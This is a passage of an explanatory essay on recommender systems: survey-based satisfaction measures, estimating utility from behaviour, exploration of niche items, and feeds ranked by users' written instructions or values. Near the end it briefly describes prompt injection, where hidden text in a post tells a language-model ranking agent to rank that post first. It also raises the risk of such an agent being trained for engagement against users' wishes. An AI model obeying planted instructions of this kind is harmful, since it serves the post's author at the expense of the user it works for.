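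Something like the second explanation is at least partly true. Yu and colleagues note that TikTok's satisfaction survey results correlate strongly with its number of daily users. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions and built their system on the one that best predicted whether people would return. "Worth your time", the question closest to asking for a judgment of value, added nothing to that prediction.

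The process for releasing features can also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is pursuing satisfaction or viewing. Suppose a company tries ten survey models that all make people slightly more satisfied, and five increase viewing while five reduce it. If it launches and publishes only the five that increase viewing, outsiders will see satisfaction and viewing rise together every time. They would see the same pattern if the company had only tried to increase viewing and reported survey results when they were favourable.

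The choice of question also matters. Asking people whether they will return asks them to predict their own behaviour, which they can do without approving of it. Marta might well say she is "very likely" to come back for more quarrels, just as a smoker might say he is very likely to smoke tomorrow. A model trained on such answers would promote the videos she wants to stop watching. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their short-term results don't establish longer-run value to users.

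The questions about interest and satisfaction avoid this problem, but they concern one video at a time. In the model of the two selves, Marta wanted five videos and watched nine. If she was satisfied with each of the nine, an item-level survey would record nine successes. It would not record that she watched four more than she wanted or that she lost sleep. A feed could raise the share of satisfying videos and still leave her worse off by keeping her up later.

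Satisfaction also depends on what people believe. Viktor would probably give the magnesium video five stars because it told him what he hoped to hear. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow conceded this in 2017, saying the company would love its satisfaction measure to push down videos denying the moon landing, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". Lewis, a critic quoted in Fortune (2019), made the same point about extremist videos. YouTube now has human evaluators judge the quality of news and information, and it ranks misleading videos lower even when their viewers like them. Fortune also reports that groups of viewers sometimes coordinate negative survey answers to sabotage a video.

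Even the claim that satisfaction rose needs some care. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that randomly assigning people to two feeds doesn't remove the bias from optional surveys, because the feed can change who answers. In the following invented example, 60% of viewers are satisfied in both groups:

| | Satisfied people who answer | Dissatisfied people who answer | Share of answers that are "satisfied" |
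|---|---|---|---|
| Old feed | 2.0% | 1.0% | 75.0% |
| New feed | 2.1% | 1.0% | 75.9% |

The share of satisfied answers rises by 1.2% although nobody is any more satisfied. That is more than the 0.929% in Kuaishou's first scenario, and Li and colleagues describe no correction for who answered. This bias can also hide an improvement. When Yu and colleagues corrected TikTok's test results for it, the measured fall in complaints about sexual content grew from 1.44% to 3.9%.

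The drops in complaints are better evidence of a real benefit than the survey scores, because a system trained to predict the answers to a question should do well when its makers ask the same question again. Reports, dislikes and "not interested" are separate signals that users give without a prompt, and they fell at both TikTok and Meta. Users seem to have got fewer videos they objected to, which is a benefit even if we can infer little from it about the rest of their lives.

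None of these accounts includes a launch that raised satisfaction but lowered engagement, which would be stronger evidence that a company was following its users' answers even against its own interests. The nearest case is YouTube's move from clicks to watch time in 2012, which immediately cut views by 20%. YouTube kept the change because it believed viewers would get more value, but it gives no satisfaction figures for that period, and watch time is also a form of engagement.

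A company could look for such a case by raising the weight on predicted satisfaction in steps, with a separate test group for each weight, until viewing time began to fall. If satisfied answers kept increasing past that point, the survey would be measuring something people want that viewing time does not. The company would then have to choose between more viewing time and more satisfied answers.

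## Estimating utility from behaviour

Survey answers are scarce, so some researchers try to estimate utility from the interaction log. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that this requires a theory of how wants lead to actions. A few such theories are now precise enough to compute with, but each relies on assumptions that are false for some users.

### One button with a known meaning

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) treats utility as a hidden yes-or-no variable. The user either values an item or doesn't, and this influences everything she does with it. The aim is to estimate the probability that she values the item, given all her recorded actions, and to rank by that probability instead of a hand-weighted sum.

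To do this, they choose one action as an anchor and assume they know what it means. On Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on an item she values. The method makes three further assumptions:

1. Whatever else the user did with an item, her chance of pressing the button depends on whether she values it.
2. Pressing the button doesn't affect the other recorded actions. This is usually plausible, because people press it last.
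3. A press is equally strong evidence whatever the user did beforehand, such as clicking on the item.

Suppose people press the button on 10% of the items they don't value and on none of those they do. If 4% of clicked items get the button, then 0.04 / 0.10 = 40% of clicked items were unvalued. With u for the unvalued share and v for the valued share, the two equations behind this are

no press: 0.96 = 0.9u + 1v

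press: 0.04 = 0.1u + 0v

The four coefficients form a matrix, and inverting it gives u = 0.4 and v = 0.6. The first assumption guarantees that the inverse exists. If value made no difference to whether users pressed the button, the two columns of the matrix would be the same, and the equations would have no unique solution.

The 10% can't be calculated from the log alone, because nobody knows which items users didn't value. Milli and colleagues assume that users value half of all items. If users press the button on 5% of all items, and all of these belong to the unvalued half, the rate in that half is 10%. But if 80% of items were unvalued, the rate would be 6.25%, and the unvalued share of clicked items would be 64%. Changing the assumption multiplies every action's unvalued share by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which actions are the best signs of value. The figures can therefore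 be used to compare actions, but not to determine how many clicks were worthwhile.

### What the button showed on Twitter

The researchers applied the method to three days of notifications that Twitter's algorithm had sent to millions of users, such as news that several accounts had liked a tweet. They compared three models of how the actions depend on one another. The simplest, naive Bayes, treats all actions as independent given whether the user values the item. The second adds technical requirements, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it. The full model also accounts for people being more likely to press "See less often" after clicking on a notification or opening it.

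The table shows the estimated probability that the user values an item, given one action:

| Action | Naive Bayes | Technical requirements only | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watch the video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Like | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Linger for over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
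| Quote the tweet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The starting probability that a user values an item is 0.5. The two simpler models give a lower probability after a click, so they treat the click as evidence that the user doesn't want the item. These models are wrong because people often click an item to find out what it is before they complain about it. Suppose people press the button on 10% of all unvalued items, but on 20% of the unvalued items they have clicked. If 4% of clicked items get the button, then 20% of clicked items are unvalued, but a model that uses the average rate will estimate 40%.

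A larger error of this kind can produce impossible results. If 12% of some group of items got the button, a rate of 10% would imply that 120% of them were unvalued. Most of the naive Bayes estimates were negative, and the table shows them as zero.

The full model can also learn what combinations of actions mean. A long stay in the app gives a probability of 0.906 if it follows opening a notification from the phone's home screen, but only 0.641 if it follows a click inside the app, since the user was already there. An ordinary weighted sum gives time in the app the same weight in both cases.

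The estimate for clicks is less trustworthy than it looks because it depends on an assumption about what users value. The full model requires the click rates for items that people value and for items they don't. To estimate these rates, the researchers compared the algorithm's notifications with others that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that users valued half of the algorithm's notifications and none of the random ones. If people clicked on 3% of the algorithm's notifications and 2% of the random ones, the click rate for valued items would be 4%, and two thirds of clicked items would be valued. The estimate for clicks comes from this comparison alone and doesn't use the button. It will be too high if the algorithm had learned to send tempting notifications, a risk that the paper acknowledges.

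The last two rows of the table are also doubtful. People often quote a tweet to mock it, and they may linger on one that annoys them. The method would count both as signs of value unless they also press "See less often". It can detect only the kinds of dissatisfaction that lead people to press that button.

### When people misuse the button or never press it

People sometimes press such a button on items they value. Several people in the "Not interested" interviews described earlier had used it because they wanted more variety. If users press the button on 2% of valued items and 10% of unvalued ones, the 4% rate for clicked items implies that 25% of them were unvalued, rather than the 40% implied if users never press it on valued items. Milli, Belli and Hardt rejected the like as an anchor for a similar reason, since people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

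People who never press buttons cause a larger error. Suppose half of all users press the button on 20% of the items they don't value and the other half never press it, for an average of 10%. The second group accounts for four fifths of the videos watched to the end, and half of all videos watched to the end were unvalued. Users then press the button on 0.5 × 0.2 × 20% = 2% of these videos. Using the 10% average, the model estimates that 80% were valued, when the true figure is 50%. Real errors could be larger, since most controls are used by only a few percent of users.

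The paper reports no engagement figures, on the grounds that a measure of value should differ from engagement. Instead, it checks whether the estimates look sensible and recommends testing them further against interviews and surveys. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't show whether people would be happier with a feed ranked by this measure.

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask how to choose the weights in the weighted sum. They favour actions that reliably reflect value to users, that a model can predict with little error, and that content producers can't easily manipulate. They applied this approach to about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. The weights that were best for users gave them more value than weights that ignored prediction error. These weights also reduced misinformation, although the theory wasn't designed to do that.

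YouTube now uses a model that allows for differences in how readily people press buttons. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, describe a system for its short videos that predicts each action in two parts:

log-odds of the action = baseline + advantage

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The baseline uses only the video's length, the context of the session and the user's general tendency to act. The advantage can use all the system's information about the user and the video. Training prevents errors in the total from changing the baseline, so the advantage has to account for whatever the baseline couldn't.

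Suppose Marta likes 1% of the videos she sees and Viktor likes 20%. The model predicts a 3% chance that she will like a certain video and a 30% chance that he will:

| | Usual rate | Predicted rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 1% | 3% | 1.12 |
| Viktor | 20% | 30% | 0.54 |

Viktor is ten times as likely to press the button, but the video has twice the advantage for Marta.

The system derives these advantages from three hidden numbers that represent how much of the video the user will consume, how actively she will respond, and whether her response will be positive or negative. Satisfaction surveys and negative actions determine which direction counts as positive. The ranking leaves out the second number because a strong reaction can be a good or a bad sign. In a 14-day A/B test, YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment rose by 2.67%. Chang and colleagues don't define that measure,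 so it is hard to tell how much the gain reflects people's own judgments.

This model no longer treats a lack of reaction as approval when a user never presses any buttons. But it can infer whether she responds positively or negatively only from people with similar habits. Quarrels that Marta watches for longer than the baseline predicts would still get a high consumption score, and only a predicted negative reaction could offset it.

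### Return visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) infers utility from when people come back to an app. As in the two-selves model, the user has an impulsive side (System 1) and a deliberate side (System 2), but here both can bring her back. The model assumes that the pull of impulse fades quickly and the effect of utility lasts.

They model visits as a point process, which describes events that occur at random times. Its intensity, λ(t), is the expected rate of visits at time t. In the type they use, called a Hawkes process, each visit temporarily raises the rate of later ones:

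λ(t) = μ + Σ [ a₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′)) ]

The sum runs over all past visits, at times t′, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past visits. Each visit triggers, on average, a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through utility. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, which is faster than the utility effect's rate, β₂.

What the user saw determines how large the effects are:

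a₁ = φ(s·u₁), a₂ = φ(s·u₂), where φ(x) = (x + 1)/4

Here, s is the average embedding of the items in the session, and u₁ and u₂ are the user's embeddings for impulse and utility. The function φ keeps each effect between 0 and 0.5, so that visits can't trigger further visits without limit.

Suppose that one evening of quarrel videos gives Marta a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and one evening of a cookery course gives her the reverse. With β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 per day, each evening adds the following to her rate of visits:

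| Time since the session | Quarrels, visits per day | Cookery course, visits per day |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Extra visits in total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A platform that only counted return visits would score the two evenings equally, even though most of the visits after the quarrels come within hours. So in this model, the timing of visits can separate utility from impulse, but retention alone can't.

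To estimate the parameters, the method looks for the values that make the recorded visits most probable. It maximises

Σ ln λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt

where the tᵢ are the times of the visits. The first term favours a high rate at the moments when the user arrived, and the second penalises a high rate the rest of the time. The system then ranks items by their dot product with u₂ and ignores u₁.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that only one set of parameters can produce a given pattern of visits, provided the two speeds differ. The proof relies on a classical result that a mixture of two decaying exponentials can be separated in only one way. They also prove that the estimates converge on the true values as data accumulate. Both results require known item embeddings and sessions varied enough to reveal every dimension of the user's tastes. They also require that what a user sees does not depend on when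 she visited before, which fails whenever the feed adapts to her last visit.

All the tests used data simulated from the model itself, with 1,000 items and embeddings of ten numbers. The method recovered the parameters, and its ten recommended items reached the highest possible utility. A stand-in for engagement ranking, which maximised the dot product with u₁ + u₂, reached about half that utility even when impulse and utility conflicted only slightly. When the two speeds were equal, the estimates of u₁ and u₂ were very poor.

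The test of different speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that much data. The paper suggests pooling visits from people who behave alike. This would make the method more practical, but it would estimate a group's preferences rather than one person's.

### When habit looks like utility

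The model assumes that the slower effect is utility, which visit times alone can't establish. Habit can make this assumption false. If Marta opens the app every night regardless of what it showed her before, her habit becomes part of μ and distorts the estimate little. But if quarrel videos gradually build a habit of opening the app, their effect will last, and the model will count it as utility. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of the model and accept that people may return to a platform that doesn't serve their goals. They still expect the method to be a better guide on average than engagement, citing evidence that utility and retention are correlated.

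The model could also make the opposite error. Like a measure based on session length, it would favour the drawn-out series on knife sharpening over the one clear lesson, because the lesson gives Marta no reason to come back.

Some newer industrial work uses more specific kinds of return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a Pinterest project, looks at whether people go back to something they saved, such as a ramen recipe. It reports that 19.5% of users saw a saved item again the next day, and 8.7% did so on the ninth day. Going back to a recipe is probably better evidence of its worth than opening the app, because the user has picked out the item twice. But this measure can't be used for videos that people enjoy but would never save.

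*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) gives a recommendation credit for what the user does afterwards, including further saves, long clicks and return visits. It also models negative patterns that predict poor long-term results. This method covers a longer period of behaviour than a click does. However, it treats a deeper session as a good sign, which the two-selves model gives reason to doubt, and it does not try to separate utility from impulse.

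### Comparing choices with ratings

Anwar and colleagues separate the two by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. They assume that both depend on enrichment and temptation, but that ratings give enrichment more weight, because people reflect more when they rate something. Suppose that enrichment, E, counts for a quarter in choices and three quarters in ratings, and temptation, T, makes up the rest:

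choice score = ¼E + ¾T

rating score = ¾E + ¼T

Solving for enrichment gives E = (3 × rating score − choice score) / 2. The serious documentary in the earlier example has a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5, so its enrichment is 8. The cat videos, with scores of 7 and 3, have an enrichment of 1.

If people actually gave enrichment and temptation equal weight in their ratings, both rating scores would be 5. The formula would then estimate the enrichment values as 5.75 and 4, so their order would be right, but most of the difference between them would be lost. If people used the same weights for ratings and choices, the two equations would be identical, and no amount of data could separate enrichment from temptation.

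Their recommender did better than ranking by clicks or by ratings in a test based on MovieLens. But the MovieLens ratings don't include a record of what each member was shown, so the researchers had to simulate the choices. They also assumed that temptation did not influence the ratings. A real platform would have data on choices but few ratings, and it would need to ask people how worthwhile their other activities are.

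### Niche items beside popular ones

Ranking by engagement can lose utility even when users have no self-control problems. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar show this in a model where a user repeatedly chooses between recommended items and something outside the platform, and always takes the best option. Most users prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content. The platform doesn't know which group a user belongs to, but can learn this from their choices. Utility is lost because each choice of a recommended item counts as one unit of engagement, however much the user values the item.

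In a simple example with invented numbers, the platform can show two items per visit. A popular item appeals to any user with probability 0.8, and is worth 1 to her if it does. A niche item has fans among 5% of users, who always choose it and for whom it is worth 10. Other users never choose it and get nothing from it. If the platform shows two popular items, the chance that at least one appeals to a user is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

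A platform could instead show one popular and one niche item on the first visit. It would then show niche items to those who chose one and two popular items to everyone else:

| Policy | Engagement per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular items every time | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Mix, first visit only | 0.810 | 1.260 |
| Mix first, average over 10 visits | 0.947 | 1.397 |
| Mix first, average over 100 visits | 0.960 | 1.410 |
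| Best possible, if the platform knew the fans | 0.962 | 1.412 |

The last two rows illustrate Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar's limit result. As a platform gives more weight to future visits, a policy that begins with a mix comes close to both the best possible utility and the best possible engagement. The policy only has to give a fan the chance to choose the niche item, without measuring that it is worth 10 to her.

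Mixing popular and niche items loses little engagement, because one popular item already gets an engagement of 0.8 and a second raises it by only 0.16. A platform with room for a single item would have to give up the full 0.8 to find out whether a non-fan liked niche content.

A platform that cares only about engagement still has little reason to try this. It loses 0.15 in engagement on the first visit, and finding the fans adds only 0.002 on each later visit, so it needs 75 later visits to recover the loss. If only 1% of users were fans and each got a utility of 50 from a niche item, recovery would take 395 visits, although about as much utility would be at stake. In both cases, a platform that ran a two-week test would probably reject the mix.

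The policy depends on people recognising what is good for them when they see it. Marta would have passed over film X because she expected too little from it, and the platform would have concluded that she was not a fan. Impulse causes the opposite mistake. If the niche item is a video of a quarrel that she can't resist, the platform will show her more of them. A method designed for users without self-control problems can therefore leave users who have them worse off.

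A recent Netflix experiment with 8.5 million subscribers shows that recommending fewer hits needn't reduce engagement (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*). For 60 days in 2025, one group kept an unchanged recommender while the other received every improvement that Netflix released. The improvements shifted recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly towards moderately popular ones. The least popular half hardly gained. Viewing time rose by 0.37% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%.

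This supports the idea that recommenders rely too heavily on popular items, but it doesn't test the mixing policy, because Netflix had improved its predictions without deliberately promoting less popular titles. The evidence on utility is mixed. People gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but the share of titles they rated positively fell slightly, perhaps because they were playing titles they would otherwise have skipped. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), an earlier study of Netflix, suggests that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but it models only what people choose.

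More variety doesn't always help, either. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) measured utility by how often a system correctly predicted a user's next interaction. With one standard recommender on data from the music service Last.fm, accuracy fell steadily as exploration increased. On MovieLens, any improvement soon levelled off. This measure gives a discovery worth 10 to a fan no more weight than a popular item worth 1, so we can't tell from these results whether the benefits of exploration outweighed its drawbacks.

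## Ranking by values and instructions in the user's own words

Marta could write down what she wants instead of leaving a system to infer it from her behaviour. She might write, "Fewer videos of people fighting, and more that leave me better informed." Until recently, a recommender could make little use of such a request. The numbers in an embedding aren't labelled, so Marta couldn't find the one that represents fighting and lower it.

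A language model can describe a cluster of videos in words and judge how well each video fits a sentence. In a statement listed by the Civic Tech Field Guide, Instagram says these abilities now let it show people the interests its system has inferred and let them reply with what they actually want.

### From a sentence to a ranked feed

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a system that ranks posts by users' written instructions. They built it at Princeton for Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers supply feeds. It works in four steps:

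1. The user describes the feed she wants. A language model, GPT-4o, turns this into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit, and she can edit both.
2. The system collects posts from those sources, at first up to 100 from each, and checks for new ones every 30 minutes.
3. The model gives each post a score from 0 to 10 for how well it fits her instructions.
4. The system combines this score with how recent and how popular the post is, in proportions that she chooses.

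An instruction can refer to qualities that a keyword filter would miss. Schwarz (2026), in *What happens when social media users take back control?*, gives the example of someone who wants funny posts about dogs and news of Arsenal football club, but nothing distressing or political. If Marta could use Bonsai for her videos, the third step might look like this:

| Her instruction | Score | Example |
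|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefer practical lessons | 8–10 | How to sharpen a kitchen knife |
| Prefer local politics | 5–7 | The city council's budget explained |
| (nothing specified) | 3–4 | Dog on a skateboard |
| Show fights less often | 1–2 | Neighbours quarrel over a hedge |
| Never show miracle cures | 0, removed | "Magnesium cures migraine" |

This almost reverses the order that her viewing time would suggest. Engagement can still affect the ranking in the fourth step, because Bonsai measures popularity by adding up likes, replies (counted twice) and reposts (counted three times). But these reactions come from other people, and Marta decides how much weight they get.

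To check the scores, seven annotators compared 420 posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds with the instructions for those feeds. They rated 70% of the posts relevant or better and 16% not relevant, and said that another 7% should have been excluded. At that rate, a feed of 30 posts contains about two that the user had asked not to see. This test measures how well the posts match the instructions, so it would miss cases where the instructions don't express what the user meant.

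Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, then tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days. In interviews, they said it helped them find new material and filter out irrelevant or toxic posts, but took more effort than they were used to. Each regenerated a feed by hand about seven times on average. Most people would probably tolerate less work than these volunteers did.

Ranking by each user's own instructions also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to evaluate every post separately for every user. If 10,000 people with different instructions share a pool of 1,000 new posts, that makes 10 million evaluations. A fixed list of values takes much less computation, because the model labels each of the 1,000 posts once and the same labels are used for everyone.

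### Ranking by nineteen values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, took their list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes 19 basic values. The theory arranges them in a circle, with similar values side by side and conflicting ones, such as caring and achievement, on opposite sides. GPT-4o reads a post and rates how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by

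score = Σ weight × label

Suppose Marta gives "independent thoughts" a weight of 1, "respect" 0.5 and "novelty" −0.5. With invented labels, three of her videos would score as follows:

| | Independent thoughts | Respect | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city council's budget explained | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A friend sings a cover song | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neighbours quarrel over a hedge | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

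The example shows two limits of a fixed list. First, being well informed is not one of the 19 values, so Marta has to settle for "independent thoughts", defined as the freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities. Second, "respect", defined as avoiding upsetting or harming others, does not lower the quarrel's ranking, because the scale has no negative numbers and a video that violates a value gets the same 0 as one unrelated to it. She has to lower "novelty" instead, which will also hide exciting videos she would like.

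The model's labels can also be wrong. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 4,562 posts. On average, the model was 0.95 points from the human consensus and an individual rater was 1.07 points from it, so by this measure the model does about as well as a typical person. It did slightly worse than people on three values, including pleasure and novelty, which were the two most prominent values in X's ordinary feed. And because individual raters differ from the consensus by about a point, a label that matches the consensus may still be wrong for Marta.

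The researchers then tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. In the first experiment, 141 American X users answered a 57-item questionnaire about what matters to them, and a browser extension collected posts from their "For You" feeds. For each of four values that a participant held strongly, the researchers took about 270 of these posts and showed the top 20 in two orders, one by the value and one by X's ranking. The participant then said which feed contained more of the value. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders, then tried to pick out the resulting feed.

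| Feed ranked by | Correct answers | Recognised, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly held value, at full weight | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider | 72.6% | 45% |
| Several sliders | 61.5% | 23% |

The last column adjusts for guessing, which would be right half the time. Recognition in the first experiment ranged across values from about 90% for caring to 47% for avoiding upsetting others. It fell once people moved more than one slider, then stayed roughly level however many they moved.

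These experiments show that stated values can be used to rank a feed, at least for one value at a time. They did not measure whether people preferred the new feed or would keep using it. Among the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the new order had almost no correlation with X's order, even though X had selected all the posts. Their slider settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire answers. The settings and answers may differ partly because of noise, but someone can also value tradition without wanting to read about it.

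### Values that belong to the whole feed

In the feed-building study by Kim and colleagues, participants named the values themselves. Eleven of the 20 mentioned accuracy, nine informative content, seven relevance and five entertainment. Participants also often mentioned balance between political sides and avoiding inflammatory posts.

The participants then turned these values into rules for ranking. One put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would not get a run of posts from one side. A formula that scores each post separately can't follow this rule, because balance depends on which posts appear together. If the model gives "balanced" posts a high score, it may fill the feed with posts that each describe both sides, rather than a mixture of opinions. To produce the mixture, a system would need another step that compares the top posts with each other, like the one many recommenders use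 to avoid repeating a topic.

Values can also conflict within a single post. One participant hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to increase hostility between the parties. The instruction "accurate and not divisive" doesn't determine how to rank that post. Two others wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so they built something close to an engagement ranking. A language model with good information about sources could have helped them, but a "trustworthy" slider would have helped only if somebody else had rated the sources.

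### MySky

*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed by Renée DiResta and Jonathan Stray that users control with sliders rather than written instructions. It is the largest of the Bluesky projects described here. More than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026).

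One group of sliders sets the share of posts that come from each source: accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics she has liked before, and popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others, so she has to decide which sources matter most. She can, however, turn up the sliders for all 19 values at once.

Another group sets the weights for two predictions, whether she will engage with a post and whether it is constructive. Reasoning, personal experience, curiosity and compassion raise the constructiveness score, while scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. An angry post can still rank first if engagement has enough weight. Suppose a furious post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and a thoughtful reply scores 0.5 and 0.6. If the system adds the weighted scores, equal weights of 0.5 put the reply first, by 0.55 to 0.50. Weights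 of 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness put the furious post first, by 0.68 to 0.52.

The feed gained many users in a short time, which is a good sign that people will try one with visible controls. But it works without any adjustment, and the published figures don't include how many people have moved a slider. Written requests such as "keep the politics, but show me less outrage" are only a future possibility on MySky.

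In *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) consider poor usability a major barrier to adoption. Their system, PILOT, puts the controls inside the Bluesky feed so that people can adjust the feed while they browse. Their user study suggests that this gives people a greater sense of agency.

### What Meta's platforms offer

Instagram users can see the list of topics that the system has inferred they are interested in, and correct it. Instagram introduced these controls, called "Your Algorithm", for its short videos in December 2025 and extended them to its main feed and Explore page in June 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (Sizov, 2026).

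Facebook followed on 13 October 2026 with a version that accepts descriptions in the user's own words. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that people add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. Recommendations can change within the same session, but Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals.

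That combination can unintentionally weaken an instruction. Suppose a quarrel video has a predicted engagement score of 0.9 and a cookery video has 0.5. Marta asks for fewer quarrels, so the system subtracts 0.5 from the score of every quarrel video. The quarrel video now scores 0.4 and ranks below the cookery video. But a few quarrels still get through, she watches them to the end, and the predicted score rises to 1.1. The system still subtracts 0.5, but the quarrel video now scores 0.6 and ranks above the cookery video again. Meta may use a different formula, but any system that treats an instruction as one signal among many could behave like this.

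### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, thinks platforms now have to decide what to do when a user's instructions conflict with their clicks. He gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing articles about the illness. If the reader asks it to stop and then opens one more of these articles, it isn't obvious what the system should do.

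The answer should depend on what the later behaviour reveals, which varies by subject. Suppose that Marta has asked for fewer quarrels and fewer cookery videos, and that there is a 20% chance that she has since changed her mind about each. She then watches one of each to the end. With some invented probabilities, Bayes' rule gives:

| | Quarrel | Cookery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of watching to the end if she has changed her mind | 80% | 80% |
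| Chance of watching to the end if she hasn't | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that she has changed her mind, given that she watched | 25% | 67% |

Watching the quarrel is very weak evidence that she has changed her mind, because she would probably have watched it anyway. Cookery doesn't tempt her, so a single viewing makes a change of mind likely. A system that gives both viewings the same weight will be wrong about one of them. It will tend to override people's instructions on the subjects they find hard to resist, which is where they need those instructions most.

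One policy is to give the instruction priority over viewing history until the user changes it. This keeps Marta's midnight viewing from overriding what she asked for, but an old instruction can stay in effect after it stops being useful. She may forget that she once excluded all health videos and never learn what she is missing.

Another approach is to let instructions expire. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. The request changes their feed for three days, according to Meta (2026). That is enough for someone who wants to follow a tournament, but Marta would have to repeat her request about 120 times to see fewer quarrels for a year.

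The system could also ask again. Sizov reports that Facebook may already ask follow-up questions about what people liked or disliked in a post. But frequent questions annoy people and most people ignore surveys, so the system still needs a rule for when it gets no answer. And if the question appears just after Marta has finished a quarrel, she may answer on impulse. *Evaluating Email Digests as an Interface for Intentional Social Media Consumption* (2026), a Princeton thesis, tested a possible way around this with 17 participants. It extends Bonsai with a periodic newsletter with feedback buttons, so people can revise their preferences away from an endless feed.

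Trattner proposes making explicit whether a user is asking to see less of a topic, pause it for a month or exclude it until further notice. He would let "show less" adapt to her behaviour, but a pause should last for its stated time unless she deliberately ends it. Platforms should also explain what they will show instead. This seems right to me, but a pause that simply expires only postpones the problem. When it ends, the platform should ask the user whether to renew it, and renew it if she doesn't answer but has kept watching only what tempts her.

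Voluntary European guidelines from 2025 on protecting minors already recommend feedback controls with lasting effects. Trattner suggests testing whether excluded topics return before the agreed date.

### The case for a personal agent

Lazar and colleagues propose a language model agent that would work for the user and search many networks and websites, rather than only interpret requests inside a platform's recommender. It would keep a description of her preferences in ordinary language, which she could read and edit, and a record of what it had already shown her. She could ask why it had picked an item and correct the agent, much as she would instruct a new human assistant.

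They argue that such an agent could serve people's considered preferences rather than their impulses. It could tell Marta why film X is better than its poster suggests, look beyond a single app, and follow the plan she made in the morning even at midnight. It also wouldn't need a huge interaction log, because the model can directly compare a post with a description, so a small company could offer one, or people could run their own.

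Lazar and colleagues cite research in which preference profiles written in ordinary language performed about as well as matrix factorisation. This suggests that a short description can replace much of the interaction log for predicting a user's reactions. But a system that predicts her reactions well may not serve her considered preferences.

The objection about effort is serious because few people use even simple buttons. Lazar and colleagues concede that it has no easy solution. An agent could infer people's wishes from conversation so that they don't have to write them down, but it would again be guessing. Some young adults in Kim and colleagues' study also thought that many people have no strong preferences to write down.

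Users who write instructions may describe the person they would like to be. Tech and Social Cohesion quotes Ravi Iyer's description of these aspirational preferences as "what they want to want". Marta might ask to see only council budgets and soon stop opening the app. This risk is a reason to mix the two kinds of ranking, as some of Bonsai's users suggested. It is not a reason to ignore aspirations, since people in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues felt better off with the ideal recommendations.

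People can also fool an agent. Anyone can hide text in a post that instructs the model to rank it first, an attack known as prompt injection, and Lazar and colleagues accept that no current system is immune. People can also fool the model without hidden text if they learn which phrases it classifies as curiosity or compassion and use them in their posts.

The most troubling possibility is that the agent itself is trained to increase engagement. Lazar and colleagues expect recommenders built only inside the large platforms to inherit the platforms' incentives. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise content and advertisements. Those conversations then become part of the interaction log. A question about a subject may look like a stated preference, but the person hasn't necessarily asked to see more of it.

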